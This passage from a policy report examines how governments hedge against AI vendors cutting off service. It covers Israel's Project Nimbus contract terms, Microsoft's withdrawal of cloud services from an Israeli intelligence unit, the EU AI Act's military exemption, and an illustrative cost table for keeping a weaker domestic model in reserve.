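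Canada's fallback is therefore a working company, Cohere, that still needs accreditation and integration. Its merger with the German developer Aleph Alpha, which AI Frontiers cites as an example of middle powers pooling their strength, could bring it more customers and money, but could also give a second government a say in what it supplies.

### Israel's contracts and Microsoft's withdrawal

Israel tried to use a contract to prevent its vendors from withdrawing service. In 2021 it chose Google and Amazon for Project Nimbus, a cloud programme worth about $1.2 billion for its ministries and military. The Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported in October 2025 that the terms bar the companies from suspending or restricting Israel's use of their services, even if that use breaks their own policies. The reporters relied on leaked documents and unnamed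 sources. Both companies denied evading any legal obligations.

Microsoft had no such clause, or at least none that stopped it from cutting off services. In August 2025 the same outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a huge scale. After investigating, Microsoft cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of the defence ministry in September. It said it had looked at its own business records and had not read the customer's data. A cloud host can see how much storage a customer uses and where, which was more than Anthropic could see of Claude on the Pentagon's networks.

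The withdrawal seems to have done the unit little harm. The Guardian's sources said the unit had moved the data out within days of the first report and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft could enforce its policy only on its own servers, and Israel already had another supplier that had reportedly promised not to withdraw its services.

The Nimbus terms show that a determined foreign buyer can get a strong promise from a vendor if it writes the contract before choosing one. But the promise binds only the companies. If the U.S. Commerce Department ordered Google or Amazon to stop serving Israel, the company would have to obey or face U.S. penalties, whatever it had signed.

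### No regulator for military AI in Europe

Vendors and governments in the European Union also have to settle limits on military AI by contract. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). The EU treaties leave national security to member states. The Act would still apply to a police force's use of a military system for ordinary law enforcement.

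A European developer that refused a military use would therefore have only its contract and national law to rely on. Constantin (2026), writing about Anthropic's request for a rehearing, adds that it would have no designation to challenge, which is true of American law but slightly understates the risk. The EU's 2009 directive on defence procurement allows a buyer to exclude a company it considers too unreliable to rule out risks to national security, and to rely on secret evidence in doing so. A ministry could use this power against a vendor that refused a term, much as Hegseth used the American designation against Anthropic.

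A European government that buys AI from American companies has another reason to write its own limits. Anthropic's prohibition on mass surveillance and OpenAI's amendment both protect Americans. Anthropic's terms allowed the US military to use Claude for foreign intelligence, which includes intelligence about people in other countries that buy Claude.

### What a home-grown model is worth

Most governments cannot build a model that matches the frontier. AI Frontiers notes that Meta planned $125 billion of capital investment in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, and still trailed OpenAI and Anthropic. The investor Mohandas Pai proposed that India spend about $5 billion a year on a sovereign AI fund, roughly four times the total budget of its existing AI programme. The Next Web reports that India's best home-grown models are well behind Fable 5.

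A weaker domestic model can still be worth having. Suppose the open model from the earlier example is now domestic. It is worth 70 to the buyer, with a running cost of 5 and a switching cost of 10, while the foreign model is worth 100. The buyer can use only the foreign model, use it but keep the domestic one in reserve, or use only the domestic one. In the last column, a cut-off during a war does extra harm of 300 to a military with no substitute and 100 to one that has to switch in a hurry.

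| Buyer's net benefit per year (illustrative) | No cut-off | Cut-off in peacetime | Cut-off during a war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign model only | 65 | 40 | −260 |
| Foreign model, domestic one in reserve | 72.5 | 55 | −45 |
| Domestic model only | 65 | 65 | 65 |

These figures exclude the cost of developing the domestic model. The reserve is worth its cost even in a year without a cut-off, because it lowers the foreign vendor's price to 27.5, as the open model did. If cut-offs happen only in peacetime, using the foreign model with a reserve is the best choice unless the chance of a cut-off is above 43 per cent a year. For wartime work, the domestic model is better once that chance exceeds about 6 per cent.

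On these numbers, a government should buy the best foreign model for office work and run its own, weaker model for anything it couldn't do without in a war. France's choice of Mistral for its armed forces fits this. Cyber defence is an exception, because a weaker model may miss flaws that an attacker's model finds. A government needs access to frontier models for that work, but the EU got access to Mythos about two months after the first American organisations did.

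A domestic model held in reserve also has to be ready for use. The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude, even though the replacements were already better than anything most countries could build. If nobody had accredited a domestic model, connected it to military software or practised with it before a war, it would not help for much of the first year.

Some governments may not need to build their own model. Mistral released its Large 4 model for download in October 2026, and organisations can run it on their own servers, according to Euronews' *Mistral met en ligne son modèle d'IA* (2026). Once a ministry has a copy, neither Mistral nor the French government can switch it off. Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the Indian software company Zoho, wants India to use open models, including Chinese ones, for the same reason. A Chinese model would protect India from an American export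 order, but India's military would have to trust weights that nobody can fully inspect, from a country with which India has a border dispute.
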